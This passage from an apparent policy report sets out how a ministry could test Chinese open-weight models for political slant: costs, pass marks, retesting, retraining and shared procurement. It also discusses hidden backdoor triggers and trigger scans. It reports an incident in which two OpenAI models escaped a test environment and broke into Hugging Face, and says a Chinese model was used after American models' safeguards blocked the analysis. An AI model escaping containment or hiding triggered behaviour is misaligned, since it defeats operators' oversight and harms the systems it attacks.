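Published costs per agent run vary widely with the task and the model. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. In *Video2World* (2026), a run cost less than $2 on average with small models and about $14 with Claude Opus 5. In *RECLAIM* (2026), agents tried to reproduce machine-learning papers at an average cost of $12.21 per run, 78 percent of which paid for processors to run their experiments. The text that DeepSeek V4 Flash read and wrote cost about 15 cents per run. A drafting agent has no experiments to run,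 so $2 to $14 per run is a cautious range.

A ministry that hosts the weights itself pays by the hour instead. *AIProver* (2026) quotes Amazon's September 2026 price for a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors as $55.04 an hour, or about $9,200 a week. The largest models need several such machines. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, would fill the memory of more than four.

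Suppose the ministry writes 150 pairs of tasks and runs each version five times. That is 1,500 runs per model and language, or 12,000 for four models in two languages. Kimi K3 averaged 82 minutes per run in *Video2World*. At that speed, with 50 runs at once, the whole set would take two weeks.

The human work takes longer, about 15 months of one person's time in total. If each pair needs four hours of writing and review, the tasks take 600 hours. Two readers who each spend 20 minutes on each of 800 runs add about 530 hours, and two engineers working for four months make up the rest. These hours are assumptions, and salaries differ too much between countries to give a single figure in dollars.

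| Level of effort | What it adds | Staff | Computing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse published tests | Pan and Xu's 145 questions and a CEIAS-style set about the ministry's own country, on the exact file | 2 people | About $9,000 | 1 month |
| Add local and agentic tests | Local questions, paired tasks in a sandbox, comparators, human checks | About 15 person-months | $24,000–168,000 | 4 months |
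| Add work on the weights | Comparison with the parent model, search for forbidden topics, probes, trigger scans | 3 specialists | $74,000 for one eight-processor machine, $370,000 for five | 3 more months |

Any ministry can afford the cheapest level, which would catch a model that refuses or recites slogans. It would miss an agent that answers well in conversation but drafts badly, so the labour ministry needs the middle level. The third level, work on the weights, makes more sense for a model that many ministries will share or that a state intends to build on for years. It is the hardest level to staff, and its trigger scans remain unproven on the largest models.

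### Pass marks

The ministry should set its pass marks before anyone sees a result, or it will be tempted to choose marks that the cheapest model meets.

The ministry could set the largest gap it can tolerate and pass a model only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the gap lies below that limit. This is better than passing any model that shows "no significant difference", because a small test can miss a large gap. With 50 independent runs per version, even an observed gap of 15 points would not be significant, so the model would pass on that basis. Under the interval rule, with 415 runs per version, the interval extends about 5.7 points either side of the observed gap. An observed gap of 2 points would then be compatible with a true gap of up to 7.7, so the model would pass a limit of 10 points and fail a limit of 5.

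The right limit depends on what happens to the draft. Ten points may be acceptable if an official who knows the subject rewrites everything, but five may be too many if the text goes straight to the minister. The limit should apply in both directions, since a model that is unfairly harsh on China also misleads its readers. Some errors, such as assigning the state's territory to a neighbour, need a stricter rule. If 300 independent tasks produce no such error, the error rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three.

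If all four models fail, including the comparators, the tasks may be too hard or the pass mark unrealistic. If the tasks are sound, no available model should do that work alone.

### Keeping the approval valid

A test result applies only to the model file and harness that the ministry tested. The ministry would need to repeat the full test if the weights or compression change, and run at least a short test if the system prompt, search provider or harness changes. A short test with 50 independent pairs would reliably detect only gaps of about 24 points or more.

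Developers release models faster than a ministry can test them. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and NIST records that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after its predecessor. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release, according to a Chinese summary, on the website Huxiu, of its 2026 report *Red Lines*. That would leave time for the least demanding level of testing at most.

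The ministry doesn't have to adopt every new release. Downloaded weights stay the same unless someone changes them, so it can keep using the approved file and consider an upgrade once a year. This is an advantage over a hosted model, which its owner can change at any time.

Staff will still use the agent on subjects that the test didn't cover. In a March 2026 publication, NIST points to a growing need to monitor AI systems in real settings, even though testing beforehand is valuable. The ministry could pick 40 real requests a month at random, rerun each in the sandbox with the country swapped, and have people compare the drafts. That gives 480 pairs a year, enough to detect the gap in the worked example. The ministry should also count errors and unusually short drafts by subject, and read what the agent has written to its memory.

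### When a model fails

The mildest response is to restrict the model's use. If the agent slants only its research on China, the ministry can give that research to a comparator and keep the Chinese model for the rest. The tests of DeepSeek-R1 suggest that a model that censors its answers may still be a good translator. But the ministry would have to sort requests by topic, and it could miss those that bear on China without mentioning it, such as a request about cotton uniforms.

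Retraining is more ambitious. Phan and colleagues sharply reduced one kind of slant in a small Qwen model with about 1,000 prompts, but Colville and colleagues found that none of the retrained models they tested had lost all of its Chinese "information guidance". They suspect that cost is the reason and suggest that developers in the EU use free computing time from its AI Factories programme. A retrained model is a new model, so the ministry would have to repeat the whole test, including the tests of ordinary skill.

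Switching to a comparator is usually simpler, because the ministry already has that model's test results. The comparator may cost more or write worse in the second official language, and the ministry has to weigh those drawbacks against the slant it measured in the original model. Excluding a model from all government work makes sense when the fault is serious, appears across many tasks and survives retraining.

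### Buying and testing together

Few ministries could run the middle level alone, and it would be wasteful for each to try. The United States has begun to centralise this work. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. Both are for USAi, a shared platform where agencies try out AI models. According to MeriTalk, CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. Bordoloi (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

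NIST's announcement covers performance, security and functionality in real workflows. It doesn't mention political slant, although federal agencies have been ordered to buy ideologically neutral models. The arrangement is still worth copying, because one team can maintain the sandbox and the comparators while each ministry supplies its own tasks.

Several states could also share the work. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the European Commission took part in the agent exercise, and Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks. Their network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when it shifted its focus to measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Its members already have translated tasks, marking guides and a common testing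 tool.

So far, the network has mostly learned about test methods. With 156 tasks per language and one run of each, a comparison of two languages could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more, and Seah and colleagues give more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures. A political test would be harder still because the members disagree about politics. They could share the sandbox, tools and statistics, and let each state write its own questions and set its own pass marks.

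Testing would also be easier if buyers knew which base model a product uses. Colville and colleagues describe how a developer can build on DeepSeek and publish the result under its own name, and how a company in the EU can then download that model and offer it to the public, without either having to tell users about DeepSeek. They propose amending the EU's AI Act so that companies must prominently disclose any third-party base model, and they expect this to add no cost.

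The proposed law would probably cost little but have limited benefit, because a rule about base models would miss distillation, which Aleph Alpha blames for the party-line answers of Nvidia's Nemotron. The labour ministry can ask for more in its contract. It could require the supplier to list every base and teacher model the supplier knows of, name the exact model file, announce changes in advance and allow independent testing.

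### Banning models by country of origin

Some people in Washington and elsewhere would ban all Chinese models instead of testing them. The best argument for a ban is that tests can't rule out a hidden trigger. A ban also costs far less than a test programme, covers new releases immediately, and doesn't require specialists whom a small state may be unable to hire. CNAS argues that low prices and open weights are making users dependent on Chinese systems, and it wants the United States and its allies to act together against their spread.

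Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but rejects sorting models by nationality. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American models, but their safeguards blocked it from submitting the attackers' commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which worked. A ban on Chinese models that covered private companies would have prevented Hugging Face from using it.

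Sherman's example is a good argument against a general ban but a weak one against a rule for ministries. It is a single incident in cyber defence. The obstacle was the safeguards on hosted models, so an American open-weight model might also have done the job. A ban limited to government offices wouldn't have affected Hugging Face at all.

The stronger objection to a rule restricting ministries' use of models by origin is that origin predicts behaviour poorly. Frank's readers found state propaganda in nearly all of one Chinese model's replies and in none of another's. Models of mixed ancestry would also be as hard to ban by origin as to label. Meinhardt and colleagues urge policymakers to start from a detailed understanding of how people deploy these models, which a rule based on origin doesn't require.

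For countries other than China and the United States, the argument from hidden triggers also applies to American models. Nobody can rule out a trigger in those either, and outsiders can't inspect the weights of the closed ones. How likely each government is to exploit a trigger differs, depending on the country's relations with Beijing and Washington. Taiwan has good reason to exclude Chinese models from official work whatever a test shows. The labour ministry, whose officials check every draft, could reasonably use a Chinese model that passed. It could still keep that model, and any other whose hidden behaviour would be disastrous, away from systems that can move money or shut down a power station.
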